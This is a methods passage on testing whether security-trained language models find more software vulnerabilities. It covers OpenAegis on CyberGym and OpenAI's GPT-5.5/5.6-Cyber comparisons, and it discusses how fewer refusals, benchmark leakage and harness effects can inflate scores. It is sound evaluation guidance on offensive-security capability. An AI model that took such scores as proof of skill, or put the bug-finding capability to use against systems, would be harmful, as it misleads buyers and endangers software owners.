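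A model that declines a task scores zero on it, so training that reduces refusals can raise scores without improving skill. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend a significant increase in capability. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with relaxed safeguards. The team should report refusals separately and also compare the models on only the targets that both attempted.

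A more expensive control covers several of these explanations at once. The team could train a second copy of the original model on the same amount of ordinary programming material, in the same format. If that copy also found about 84 bugs, the security content would not be the reason for the gain.

### Two published comparisons

The most useful published comparison is in *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Beihang University. The researchers had a general model, GLM 5.2, work on known vulnerabilities using a written procedure for inspecting code, exploring inputs and checking the results. They fine-tuned another general model, Qwen 3.5, on the successful sessions. They then ran four models on CyberGym with the same harness, tools, prompt and one-hour limit.

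| Model | Bugs reproduced on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, the original | 29.6% |
| OpenAegis, the trained version | 58.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 51.7% |

The 28.5-point gain is measured against the right original model, with two larger general models as reference points, and it is too large to be luck on a benchmark of this size. But the training consisted largely of worked examples with tools, so the result is little evidence that training on security text improves bug finding.

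Leakage is a more serious concern. Some of the training tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, which is also the source of CyberGym's bugs, and the paper describes no step that removed the benchmark's bugs from the training data. If the trained model solved every leaked task and still solved 29.6% of the rest, about 40% of the tasks would have had to leak to explain the whole gain (28.5 / 70.4). That seems like a lot, but the shared source makes it possible. Repeating the comparison without the overlapping bugs would show whether leakage explains the gain.

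The trained model also compiled programs with a memory checker 1,795 times across all its runs, compared with 155 for the original. The paper's conclusion mentions a "fuzzing-first strategy", so the model had apparently learned to start by running a fuzzer. Fuzzers originally found all of CyberGym's bugs, so adding a plain fuzzer as a fifth row in the table would have been informative.

The researchers never gave Qwen 3.5 the written procedure, so it is unclear how much the procedure would have helped the model without training. They gave it to GLM 5.2, which reproduced 46.5% of the bugs in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in an hour without the procedure.

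The harness also affected the score. When a session grew too long, it summarised the earlier work, as was done in the training sessions. OpenAegis fell to 52.1% when the harness kept the full history instead, and to 45.6% when it cut off the oldest part. Even the lowest figure is well above the original's 29.6%, so familiarity with summarising explains at most part of the gain.

OpenAI has published several comparisons between its security-trained models and their general counterparts. *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber beats GPT-5.5 by 85.6% to 81.8% on CyberGym, 39.5% to 25.95% on ExploitGym, and 69.8% to 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro. SEC-bench Pro is closer to bug finding than the other two because the model has to discover vulnerabilities as well as trigger them. The gains are much smaller than OpenAegis's, perhaps because GPT-5.5 was already strong, and some of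 the gains may come from fewer refusals.

In the next generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of finding new bugs and rating their severity, but worse on another that scored both the discovery of vulnerabilities and the report. OpenAI believes that shorter, less detailed reports caused the lower score. If so, separate scores for discovery and reporting would have told a buyer which model was better at finding vulnerabilities, which the single score could not show.

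In November 2026, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test of web applications without access to the source code, while GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%, according to 凤凰网. The 8.3-point gap, almost the same as in the invented case, could easily be luck if the test contained 100 flaws, but almost certainly not if it contained 1,000.

### Claims that the results would allow

| Result of the invented test | Strongest claim it allows |
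|---|---|
| The quiz score rises by six points | The model knows more about security |
| 28 bugs to 20, out of 100 | The training may have helped, and a larger test is worthwhile |
| 84 bugs to 60, out of 300, with no rise in false reports | The trained model finds more bugs of this kind in this harness and at this budget |
| The same lead, but the original catches up with the folder | The training replaces material that the original could look up |
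| The same lead, but it disappears when the tools have new names | The model has learned to use this harness |
| The same lead in a second harness and with the folder, but not over the programming-trained copy | Further training helped, but its security content may not have |
| A lead over both the original and that copy in two harnesses, and clearly more accepted bugs in live projects | The security training improved bug finding, including in software where nobody knew of a bug |
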